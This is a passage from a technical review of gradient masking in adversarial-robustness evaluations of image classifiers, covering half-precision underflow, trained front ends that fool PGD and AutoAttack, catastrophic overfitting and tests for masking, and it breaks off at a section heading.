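A gradient can also vanish between the loss and the pixels. Half precision rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. If software stores the gradient in half precision at every layer, values rounded to zero in a late layer cannot contribute to the gradient at any pixel. Yu and Xu attacked a convolutional model in half precision with the output gap held at different values, and measured higher robust accuracy where more entries of the perturbation were zero.

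In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found that an object detector failed to train in half precision because too many small gradients became zero. However, they also trained six ImageNet classifiers in half precision without correcting for small gradients, and matched the 32-bit accuracy. Attacks may be more prone to this problem than training, because they often start from an image that the model classifies correctly and confidently, where the cross-entropy gradient is already small.

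Averaging the loss over a batch of images makes each image's gradient smaller still. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 10⁻⁶ when the attack processes one image at a time. In a batch of 64, averaging reduces it to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero in half precision. Each image's perturbation affects only its own loss, so an attack has no need to average.

Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, tested how averaging the loss over a batch affects attacks on four convolutional ImageNet classifiers. They ran single-step attacks and 32-step PGD in batches of 1 to 128 images, with averaged and summed losses, at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Averaging weakened the attacks as the batches grew. The largest drop was for PGD with a limit on the total size of the change, which fooled InceptionV3 94.54% of the time on single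 images and 85.47% in batches of 128. Summing the loss removed the effect. The 16-bit attacks were weaker at every batch size, but in large batches a 16-bit attack with a summed loss often beat a 32-bit attack with an averaged one.

Redgrave and Crum attribute the effect of averaging to vanishing gradients, which is plausible in 16 bits but less so for their 32-bit results. All their batch sizes are powers of two, and dividing a floating-point number by a power of two changes neither its sign nor its digits unless the result is close to underflow. In 32 bits, dividing by 128 would turn only gradients below about 10⁻⁴³ into zero, or below about 10⁻³⁶ if the hardware replaces subnormals with zero. The attack that caused the drop on InceptionV3 divides the gradient by its length, so a constant factor should cancel. Software often adds a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero,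 which could have shortened the steps, but Redgrave and Crum did not test this.

### Loss scaling

The usual remedy for small gradients is loss scaling, which Narang and colleagues introduced for training. The software multiplies the loss by a constant before computing gradients. By the chain rule, this multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which raises small values into the range that half precision can store. A factor of 8 was enough to fix the object detector, so the gradients that mattered there were between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴. Narang and colleagues used factors of up to about 32,000 for other networks.

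A training program has to divide the gradients by the scaling constant before it updates the weights. PGD can skip this step because it uses only the signs of the gradients. Summing the loss over a batch of 128 is the same as multiplying the average loss by 128, so Redgrave and Crum's correction is a modest form of loss scaling.

If the constant is too large, gradients exceed 65,504, the largest number in half precision, and become infinite or undefined. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, explains that software such as PyTorch therefore raises the constant after successful steps and lowers it after an overflow. In training, the program can skip a step that overflows, but an attack with a fixed number of steps should lower the constant and repeat the step.

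Loss scaling may not recover every gradient. *Introduction to Computer Vision* shows an example in which all the first-layer gradients vanished without scaling, and over a third still vanished with a factor of 65,536. Scaling also cannot restore a probability that the softmax has already stored as zero. Narang and colleagues computed the softmax in 32 bits, which helps if the software applies the scale before it converts the gradient to half precision. With a factor of 65,536, the runner-up's term would then remain nonzero up to an output gap of about 27.7, or a cosine gap of 0.277 in CLIP.

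Another option is bfloat16, whose wider range normally makes loss scaling unnecessary, at the cost of more rounding error.

### Making and testing images at different precisions

An attack may also look weak if the evaluator creates the adversarial images in one precision and tests them in another. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports this effect in speech recognition, where attacks succeeded almost completely when the two precisions matched and weakened when they differed. Those attacks aimed to produce a particular transcript, and a small numerical change can easily disrupt such an attack. An untargeted attack on a classifier only has to cause some wrong answer, so it should be less fragile. In *Defending with Errors* (2022), adversarial images made on a small 32-bit convolutional network fooled its bfloat16 version 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Waseda and colleagues do not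 say whether they also used half precision to test the images from their half-precision attacks.

### Why precision hardly mattered for Yu and Xu

Yu and Xu found that precision hardly changed PGD's result on an adversarially trained convolutional model. This need not contradict the reports about CLIP. The convolutional model's output gaps did not exceed 10, so the probability of the second most likely class could not underflow even in half precision.

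It also used much smaller images. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. If two gradients have the same length and are spread evenly over the pixels, the larger image's entries are seven times smaller and more likely to round to zero in half precision. Batch size could also matter.

Redgrave and Crum's 16-bit attacks were also weaker on convolutional networks, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers cannot be the whole explanation. Their networks took 224 × 224 images and had no adversarial training, so small gradients were probably more common than in Yu and Xu's model. Transformers add another possible cause, because their attention weights can also underflow in half precision. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in CLIP during an attack.

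Redgrave and Crum's experiments are therefore the closest to a controlled test. For CLIP, all of these mechanisms remain only plausible. An evaluator could separate several of them by attacking one CLIP model in 32 bits, in half precision, and in half precision with loss scaling, using the same images, starting points and number of steps each time. If loss scaling restored the 32-bit result, small gradients would be the likely cause. If it did not, the evaluator could keep the softmaxes in 32 bits, first at the output and then in the attention heads, to find where half precision weakens the attack.

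## Masking by a differentiable front end

Gradients can mislead an attack even when they are computed accurately. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small convolutional network in front of an image classifier and trained it briefly. A vision transformer modified this way had 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but 0% under an attack that ignored the added network.

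### Architecture and training

The added network, or front end, is DnCNN, a denoiser built from convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLU activations. A skip connection carries the image past these layers, so they only have to produce a correction r(x). The front end's output is

$$f(x) = x + r(x),$$

and the original classifier, called the backbone, receives f(x) in place of x.

Boytsov and colleagues trained the front end adversarially. They attacked the combined model with PGD and updated the front end to lower the cross-entropy on the attacked images, keeping the backbone's weights fixed. They used a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ and made at most one pass through the training data, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens of passes. The trained front end barely alters an image (f(x) ≈ x), so clean accuracy hardly changes.

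The backbones were a vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches, three ResNets (18, 50 and 152 layers) and, on the CIFAR datasets only, a WideResNet-28-10. The recipe produced masking in every combination of backbone and dataset tested.

### Accuracy under each attack

The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD ran for 50 steps from five starting points. Finite-difference PGD estimates the gradient by shifting groups of pixels and measuring how the loss changes. The adaptive attack is a form of BPDA that takes its gradients from the backbone alone, which works because f(x) ≈ x.

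Boytsov and colleagues also built randomised ensembles of three models with front ends. For each prediction or gradient, the ensemble uses one of the three models, chosen at random. The table gives the vision transformer's accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | AutoAttack including Square | Square alone | Finite-difference PGD | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
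| CIFAR-10, single | 97% | 96% | 85% | at most 1% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 96% | 96% | – | 74% | 81% | 65% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, single | 84% | 80% | 59% | at most 3% | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, ensemble | 86% | 81% | – | 54% | 63% | 45% | 3% |
| ImageNet, single | 82% | 79% | 48% | at most 21% | 21% | 62% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 82% | 80% | – | 63% | 69% | 68% | 0% |

The "at most" figures follow from Square's results, because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. With samples of only 500 CIFAR images or 200 ImageNet images, the margins of error reach about 6 percentage points on CIFAR and 9 on ImageNet.

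With convolutional backbones, AutoAttack's gradient attacks left single models with 65% to 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 35% to 53% on CIFAR-100 and 26% to 31% on ImageNet. The adaptive attack reduced their accuracy to at most 3%. Masking was therefore strongest in the transformer on all three datasets, and nobody has explained why. The transformer's own softmaxes can't be the main cause, because PGD reduced the same backbone's accuracy to 1% or less without the front end.

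Adversarially training the backbone made the masking worse. For the CIFAR-10 results in the next table, the adaptive attack runs AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD on the backbone and tests the resulting images on the combined model. Boytsov and colleagues do not name the backbone.

| Model and training budget | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | AutoAttack including Square | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
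| Single, 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single, 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| Single, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Ensemble, 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble, 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| Ensemble, 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 72 points for the ensemble trained at 2/255. It was also wrong by 17 to 26 points on the single models, which contain no randomness.

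### How a differentiable model can mislead an attack

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the backbone's input, and let J_r(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the correction r. By the chain rule, the gradient at the image is

$$\nabla_x L = g + J_r(x)^{\top} g.$$

The skip connection supplies the first term, so g always reaches the image intact. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) splits the gradient of a residual network in a similar way. But a skip connection does not keep the second term small. A correction can be tiny everywhere and still have steep slopes if it rises and falls quickly.

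A made-up front end for a single pixel is f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x). It never changes the pixel by more than 0.001, and raising the pixel by the full budget of 0.031 raises the output by 0.029 to 0.033. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at about 47% of points, so an attack that follows the exact derivative would move the pixel the wrong way almost half the time. Measuring the slope between two points 0.02 apart gives a value between 0.9 and 1.1, which is accurate enough for an attack.

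For single models, finite-difference PGD left the transformer with 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100, with or without the front end. Square was also about equally effective with and without it. If the front end had been removing the attacker's changes, it should have weakened these attacks too.

Boytsov and colleagues did not test for fine ripples in the front end, but they did establish that the attacks were failing because of gradient masking. Besides the success of the adaptive attack, they point to two signs:

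- Accuracy under gradient attacks fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attack can replace the whole image.
- Finite-difference PGD was often much stronger than ordinary PGD. On adversarially trained models without a front end it was weaker, leaving a ResNet-50 with 62% accuracy compared with 53%.

They also looked for numerical faults by recording gradients during PGD on ResNet-152 models. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end. The models with front ends had more extreme gradient values, by a factor of 10 to 100, as steep slopes in r would produce.

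This rules out vanishing gradients for the ResNet-152, but they did not repeat the check on the transformer. They also did not measure how far the front end turns the gradient away from g, or find out which part of the recipe matters. The masking may have arisen because PGD attacked the combined model throughout training. The front end could lower its loss either by removing the perturbations or by spoiling the gradient that PGD followed, and spoiling the gradient may have been easier to learn in one pass at a tiny learning rate.

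### Why randomised ensembles defeat Square

Square Attack tries a random change to the image and keeps it if the loss improves. When each query may go to a different model, the loss can change just because the model did, so the attack keeps some useless changes and discards some useful ones. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ordinary vision transformers had 78% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 1% for a single transformer.

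Without front ends, that ensemble's accuracy still fell to 1% under plain PGD, because images that fooled one transformer also fooled the others. Adding front ends removes this weakness, so the full design resists both kinds of attack in AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, an ensemble without front ends was no more robust to Square than the single transformer, and both kept 18% accuracy. The three backbones may have been copies of the same pretrained network, since their results match the single model's almost exactly. With front ends, the ensemble kept 69% accuracy under Square. If the backbones were identical, small differences between three nearly invisible front ends were enough to disrupt the attack.

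AutoAttack has a method for random models, expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over 20 random draws by default. Boytsov and colleagues tested it on ensembles of a ResNet-152, a WideResNet and a vision transformer, all adversarially trained and without front ends. The ensembles' accuracy was 64% to 67% under plain PGD and 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, which is slightly below the individual models' average under PGD. Averaging therefore works when each model's gradient is useful, but it can't correct gradients that are all misleading.

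The software can make the problem worse. Since September 2021, the official AutoAttack package, *auto-attack*, has automatically checked for models that its standard version may not suit. According to Boytsov and colleagues, it responds to a randomised model with an easily missed warning that recommends a special version of AutoAttack. That version contains only gradient attacks, so a user who follows the advice no longer runs Square. Boytsov and colleagues added Square back for their own tests, and they note that a model can become random by accident if someone leaves it in training mode with dropout on.

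Averaging can also help Square. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) ran Square on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging up to ten queries at each step, and the attack's success rate reached about 70% to 80% against three earlier randomised defences. It was less successful against the paper's own defence, which rescales the logits at random. A white-box attacker facing a three-model ensemble could remove the randomness by averaging the outputs of all three models. Square should then do much better, although the 2024 paper does not try this.

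In the 2025 journal version, Boytsov and colleagues added a discussion of whether randomised ensembles could be a practical defence. One obstacle is that their adaptive attack needs only the backbone, so if the backbone is a public pretrained model, an attacker can prepare adversarial images without seeing the front ends.

### Similar defences

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. It measured robustness with AutoAttack, including the version for randomised models. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) re-evaluated the defence on a ResNet-152. In its corrected results, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack but about 11% under an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

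*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) presents a more closely related defense, with transformer backbones. It puts four small convolutional filters with skip connections in front of a frozen classifier and chooses among them at random. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so that averaging them would give an attacker little help. AutoAttack with EOT, the strongest attack tested on the ViT-B/16 version, left it with 54.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The same attack left the DeiT-S version with 48.0%.

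DRIFT also trains its filters on attacked images, but it computes the attacks on the backbone alone. When Guesmi and Shafique removed the losses that separate the gradients, the ViT-B/16 version kept 76.1% accuracy under attacks on the backbone and only 8.5% under attacks through the filters. Boytsov and colleagues trained against attacks through the front end and got the reverse. In both studies, the front end resisted the attack used in training and stayed weak against the other, which supports the idea that training on the combined model's gradient caused the masking in Boytsov and colleagues' models.

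Guesmi and Shafique argue that the complete DRIFT does not mask gradients. They found a median gradient norm of 1.67. They also compared the gradient with finite differences along random directions and found a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008, which they regard as small. But a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a gradient of that norm typically gives a slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. The mismatch is at least as large as the slope, so the check does not show that the gradient is reliable. Even a correct gradient could mislead an attack, as in the one-pixel example.

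Replacing the filters with the identity in the backward pass weakened the attack on the ViT-B/16 version. Robust accuracy was 64.2% under PGD with this replacement, compared with 56.7% under EOT alone. This is unsurprising because the filters were trained to resist attacks on the backbone. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of DRIFT, so 54.9% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

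### AutoAttack on leaderboards

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues made their comparison, its best scores were 71.1% on CIFAR-10, 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and 59.6% on ImageNet. Their vision transformer ensembles scored 74%, 54% and 63%, but the ensembles' true robust accuracies were at most 1%, 3% and 0%.

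RobustBench would not have accepted the ensembles, because it requires models to have generally non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. Its software package still listed these restrictions in May 2026, and there is no sign that the front-end results led to a change.

A single model with a front end appears to satisfy all three rules. The one with a backbone trained at 8/255 scored 60.8% under AutoAttack, which would not have topped the leaderboard but was at least 17 points too high. RobustBench also welcomes adaptive evaluations from outsiders and aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found, but this safeguard works only if someone attacks the model.

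Outside the leaderboard, researchers can apply AutoAttack to any model. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results because AutoAttack includes Square. This argument is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but Square left the single front-end model trained at 2/255 with 41.0% accuracy when the true figure was at most 15.2%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic settings.

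Adaptive attacks can fail too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. For a model with a removable front end, an evaluator should at least attack both the combined model and the backbone alone, and test every resulting image on the combined model. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have missed one of the two failures, since attacks through the front end barely affected Boytsov and colleagues' models and attacks on the backbone barely affected the simplified version of DRIFT.

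## Masked gradients during adversarial training

Boytsov and colleagues' front ends may have learned to mask gradients because PGD attacked them throughout training. Ordinary adversarial training carries a similar risk. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\; \max_{|\delta_n| \le \varepsilon} L(x_n+\delta_n,\, y_n;\, \theta),$$

where the inner maximum is the worst an attacker could do to training image n within the budget. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so training uses a short attack instead, often with ten steps and sometimes with only one.

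If masked gradients weaken the attack used in adversarial training, the model trains on images that are barely harder than clean ones and learns little about resisting a good attack. An evaluator who then uses a similar attack will report a robust accuracy that is too high, because that attack will also fail. Training can also encourage masking, since a model can lower its loss on attacked images either by classifying them correctly or by causing the attack to produce harmless images.

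### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest example is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on one-step attacks abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it in a convolutional network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) suddenly dropped, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The jump on test images shows that the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to its training images, as in ordinary overfitting.

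He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to "self-fitting". A one-step perturbation carries information about both the image and the network that produced it, and the network can learn to recognise the information about itself. Some of its convolution channels then specialise in recognising this information and suppress the others. He and colleagues also showed that catastrophic overfitting can occur in multi-step training, so adding a few steps does not guarantee that a network will avoid it. Researchers still debate the cause. As its title indicates, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

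Shao and colleagues ran into the problem when they trained a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with a fast FGSM method designed to limit this kind of overfitting. They write that accuracy under PGD "remains almost 0", so it may never have risen. They suspected that the method does not suit pretrained models or needs adjusting for them.

*SORA* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It trained a ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a medical image dataset with several fast methods, and tracked an indicator of how distorted the loss is, where 1 means almost no distortion. The indicator stayed close to 1 for the transformer but fell to about 0.7 for some ResNets. The paper concludes, in line with earlier work, that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and training methods differed.

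A one-step attack can also weaken training without causing a collapse. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained the large transformer XCiT-L12 with FGSM on ImageNet at 4/255. It scored slightly higher than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 (52.22% against 51.50% accuracy), but lower under AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD on cross-entropy (46.14% against 47.58%). These differences are close to the sampling error for 5,000 images. Retraining XCiT-L12 with a two-step attack had a larger effect, raising its accuracy under the full AutoAttack from 43.78% to 47.60%.

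### How strong the training attack is

To measure how much a short attack misses, Debenedetti and colleagues compared its loss with that of 200-step PGD:

$$d_k = \frac{L_k - L_{200}}{L_{200}},$$

where L_k is the cross-entropy after k steps. A value of zero means that the short attack is as good as the long one, and a more negative value means that it is weaker.

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, one-step attacks came closer to the 200-step PGD result throughout training on an XCiT-S12 trained with the paper's recipe than on a ResNet-50. Attacks with few steps were extremely ineffective on the same transformer trained with the usual recipe for vision transformers, so their weakness depended heavily on how the model was trained. However, 200-step PGD also follows gradients, so this comparison would miss any masking that weakened both attacks equally.

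### Special measures for transformers

Gradient clipping is one of two measures that Mo and colleagues found almost essential for adversarially training vision transformers. It limits the length of the gradient used to update the weights, in their case to 1. Without it, the gradient exploded at the start of training, and ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. With clipping, the two models reached 48.33% and 47.26% under AutoAttack. Swin-B trained successfully either way, and clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks.

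The other measure, ordinary pretraining on a large dataset, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. A ViT-B trained from scratch reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images.

Debenedetti and colleagues added a warm-up of the budget, in which ε grows steadily from zero over the first ten epochs, and a weight decay of 0.5, ten times the usual value. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. They also dropped the heavy data augmentation that transformers normally need. Applied one after another to XCiT-S12 on ImageNet, the changes had these effects:

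| Recipe | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + budget warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + high weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Most of the gain came from the lighter augmentation. The warm-up added only 0.66 points here, compared with about four for a much smaller XCiT on 100 ImageNet classes.

Jain and Dutta suspect that transformers need such measures because underflow in the attention softmaxes masks gradients during training. The evidence for this is thin. Clipping limits large gradients, so it wouldn't restore gradients that vanished through underflow. The low training accuracy of the ViT-B without pretraining also suggests that the attack was working, since masked gradients would have weakened it and left accuracy high. The problems also occur in networks without attention. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network,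 collapsed to 0.08% accuracy when trained with the usual transformer recipe but reached 44.44% under AutoAttack when trained with Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe.

Another of Mo and colleagues' experiments suggests that losing attention gradients early in training does little harm. To weaken the early training attacks, they randomly blocked the gradient through attention modules, lowering the probability of blocking from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.06% to 49.65% for ViT-B and from 34.21% to 49.16% for ConViT-B, a transformer with convolution-like attention, but fell from 46.89% to 44.38% for Swin-B. They tuned the number of epochs separately for each model, which favours the method. Losing attention gradients throughout training could still be harmful.

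### Training with attention scaling

Jain and Dutta's remedy is to repeat their search for attention scaling factors during training. Every few epochs, they freeze the weights and search for a new factor s for each attention block, using the same feature distance as in their attack and the same upper limit of 1. The model then trains as usual with the new factors, and its weights adapt to them. Results were stable when the searches were 5 to 40 epochs apart, and training took about 1% longer.

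The factors are part of the finished model, so an attack on that model targets the classifier someone would deploy. This avoids the main problem with their attack, which is that it changes the model being tested.

The experiments used ViT-B/16, trained for 110 epochs with ten-step attacks, extra synthetic images, pretraining and gradient clipping. Every run included pretraining and gradient clipping, so the experiments do not show that scaling makes them unnecessary. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the result for ordinary training before each arrow and the result with scaling after it. The gap is PGD-100 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points.

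| Training method or model | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 59.12% → 58.12% | 53.14% → 56.61% | 5.98 → 1.51 |
| TRADES | 60.12% → 59.01% | 54.03% → 57.34% | 6.09 → 1.67 |
| TRADES with AWP | 60.48% → 59.78% | 56.03% → 57.73% | 4.45 → 2.05 |
| MART | 59.13% → 57.87% | 54.12% → 55.78% | 5.01 → 2.09 |
| XCiT-S12 | 61.48% → 59.94% | 56.14% → 57.42% | 5.34 → 2.52 |
| Mo and colleagues' recipe | 60.03% → 58.46% | 55.03% → 56.79% | 5.00 → 1.67 |

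AutoAttack accuracy rose and PGD-100 accuracy fell in every row. The same happened in all six comparisons on CIFAR-100. An evaluator who used only PGD-100 would have concluded that the method made the models less robust.

The gains are larger than the variation between runs. According to Jain and Dutta's supplement, three runs of TRADES with scaling averaged 57.61% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. On ImageNet-100, the gains were about 1.5 points.

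The XCiT comparison is less certain. Jain and Dutta write that they trained XCiT-S12 for 300 epochs both with and without scaling. But the clean and AutoAttack accuracies they list without scaling (90.06% and 56.14%) are identical to those Debenedetti and colleagues published for a model fine-tuned for 20 epochs. If Jain and Dutta took the baseline from that work, longer training could explain some of the gain.

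Jain and Dutta claim that PGD-100 with their scaling attack stays within one point of AutoAttack. Their table covers 12 training set-ups on two datasets, and the difference exceeds one point in 6 of these 24 comparisons, including TRADES on CIFAR-10, where it is 1.46 points. The average difference is about 0.8 points.

### The budget sweep

Jain and Dutta found further evidence of masking by running 20-step PGD with increasing budgets. The model trained with ordinary PGD kept some accuracy even at ε = 100/255, while the accuracy of the model trained with scaling fell to zero at 65/255. A budget of 100/255 lets an attacker remove most of an image's contrast, so true robust accuracy should be close to zero, and PGD was probably failing on the model with ordinary training.

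Masked gradients could be the reason, but so could steps that were too small. Jain and Dutta do not state the step size for this test, but they used code from Mo and colleagues, who evaluated their own models with 20 steps of 2/255. Those steps move a pixel by at most 40/255 in total. From a random starting point within a budget of 100/255, only about a fifth of the pixels could reach the limit in the direction the attack moved them.

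The same restriction would have applied to both models, so step size alone does not explain the difference between them. But at large budgets the random starting noise causes much of the accuracy loss, and one model may tolerate noise better. Adding the scaling attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to zero near 60/255, though this was measured on the altered model.

A smaller sweep in the supplement used PGD-100 on a ViT-B/16 trained with AWP. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 11.9 points when the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, but by only 5.0 more when it doubled again to 16/255. This flattening is harder to attribute to step size, because a hundred steps of 2/255 could cross the whole budget several times. The attack may have been failing, or the model may classify some images very securely.

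Debenedetti and colleagues ran a similar sweep with AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step size. The accuracy of an XCiT-S12 trained at 4/255 fell steadily to about zero at 16/255. Repeating the large sweep on the two ViT-B/16 models with a self-adjusting attack would remove the doubt about step size.

### Underflow or smaller attention logits?

Jain and Dutta attribute their gains to stronger training attacks, from which the model learns more. They argue that the attacks are stronger because scaling keeps the attention logits small, so fewer exponentials underflow. The smaller gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. For example, smaller logits also reduce saturation, which weakens the gradient through the attention weights well before underflow occurs.

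The 1.5-point gap left after scaling suggests that scaling does more than remove masking inside the attention heads. In Shao and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 3.8 to 4.5 points higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack for two adversarially trained convolutional networks, which have no attention softmax, and 4.1 and 4.7 points higher for their ViT. Mo and colleagues' ordinary training left gaps of 3.0 to 4.5 points between PGD-100 and AutoAttack across ten transformers. A gap of about four points therefore seems normal with or without attention, and if scaling only removed masking inside the attention heads, one would expect it to leave a gap of about that size. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differed.

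AWP, which perturbs the weights during training, is not designed to prevent underflow, but adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points and narrowed the gap from 6.09 to 4.45. Scaling then added only 1.7 points, compared with 3.3 without AWP. The benefits of the two methods may partly overlap, since the search for scaling factors also perturbs the model during training.

The XCiT result supports the same conclusion. Underflow is unlikely in most of XCiT's layers, yet it gained 1.3 points from scaling, not much less than Mo and colleagues' recipe gained. The doubt about XCiT's baseline weakens this evidence.

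Small attention logits can also arise for reasons unrelated to rounding. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer with one attention layer. With a small perturbation budget, its attention learns to pick out the informative patch. With a moderate budget, the perturbations cancel this signal, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the model behaves like a linear one. The model can still become robust if the training data are informative enough. Masking doesn't affect this result because the analysis assumes exact arithmetic and a perfect attack. The analysis shows that nearly uniform attention is compatible with robustness, but not that it improves robustness. It also starts from random weights, whereas Jain and Dutta started from a pretrained model.

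Underflow remains possible, especially if Jain and Dutta trained in half precision. They do not report the attention logit gaps of the trained models.

Two additional training runs would help distinguish between the explanations. One would compute the training attacks in 64-bit arithmetic and change nothing else. If underflow was the cause, this should reproduce much of the gain. The other would keep the attention logits small without a search, for example with query-key normalisation or a fixed s below 1. If this matched the gain from the search, and the 64-bit attacks made no difference, smaller logits would be enough to explain the improvement.

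## Tests for masking and what each one detects

Most tests for gradient masking look for a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
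- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that these signs may not cover every case. For example, a model with saturated attention heads could show none of them. Other tests examine the gradients or the logits directly. All of these tests are useful only while some robust accuracy remains, because a robust accuracy that a valid attack has reduced to zero can't be an overestimate.

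### Exact zeros in the gradient

The evaluator computes the loss gradient at each step of the PGD attack and records the share of entries that are exactly zero. If every entry is zero, PGD cannot change the image.

The count of zero gradients should cover every step of PGD, because a count at the first step alone can understate the problem. In the ballot study, Mahmood and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on data that included ambiguous marks. Only 179 of 1,000 clear bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, yet cross-entropy greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

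Zero gradients can also be harmless at the perturbation budget of interest. A small convolutional network trained on the same data had a zero gradient at the first step for 498 of 500 marked bubbles. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was still 82.5% under cross-entropy and 82.4% under the margin loss, and at 16/255 it was 50% under both. The marked bubbles withstood changes of that size under either loss. Cross-entropy gave a false result only from 32/255, where it left 49.8% robust accuracy and the margin loss left 0%. A zero gradient therefore shows that PGD could not search around an image, but does not show that there was an adversarial example to find.

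Checking for zero gradients misses any masking that leaves the gradient nonzero. Rounding can remove the true class's term from the gradient but leave the other terms, a saturated attention head still passes gradients through its values and the residual connection, and a trained front end can produce large gradients that point in the wrong direction.

### Finite differences

A finite-difference test measures the slope of the loss directly and compares it with the slope that the gradient predicts. For a direction v and a small step η, the two should agree:

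$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \approx v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x).$$

A large disagreement relative to the slope suggests that the software computed the gradient wrongly, for example because an operation has no derivative or half precision rounded small values to zero.

The test can fail at the output softmax, because 32-bit arithmetic may round the cross-entropy of a confident, correct prediction to zero at both points. The measured slope is then also zero, so it matches a gradient that has underflowed. A safer version takes a PGD step and checks whether the margin loss rises. This would catch the error in the earlier three-class example, where rounding made PGD brighten a pixel it should have darkened.

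A saturated attention head also passes the test, but it does so because its gradient is correct. In the two-key head with a gap of 20, lowering the gap by 0.01 changes the output by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, as the derivative predicts. This small step does not reveal that a large one would switch the output almost completely. Larger steps reveal the switch only if they change the gap enough, and steps in a random direction are unlikely to do so.

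Larger finite-difference steps help when a front end's output has fine ripples, because they average over the ripples. This may be why Boytsov and colleagues' finite-difference attack worked much better than PGD.

### The DRIFT check

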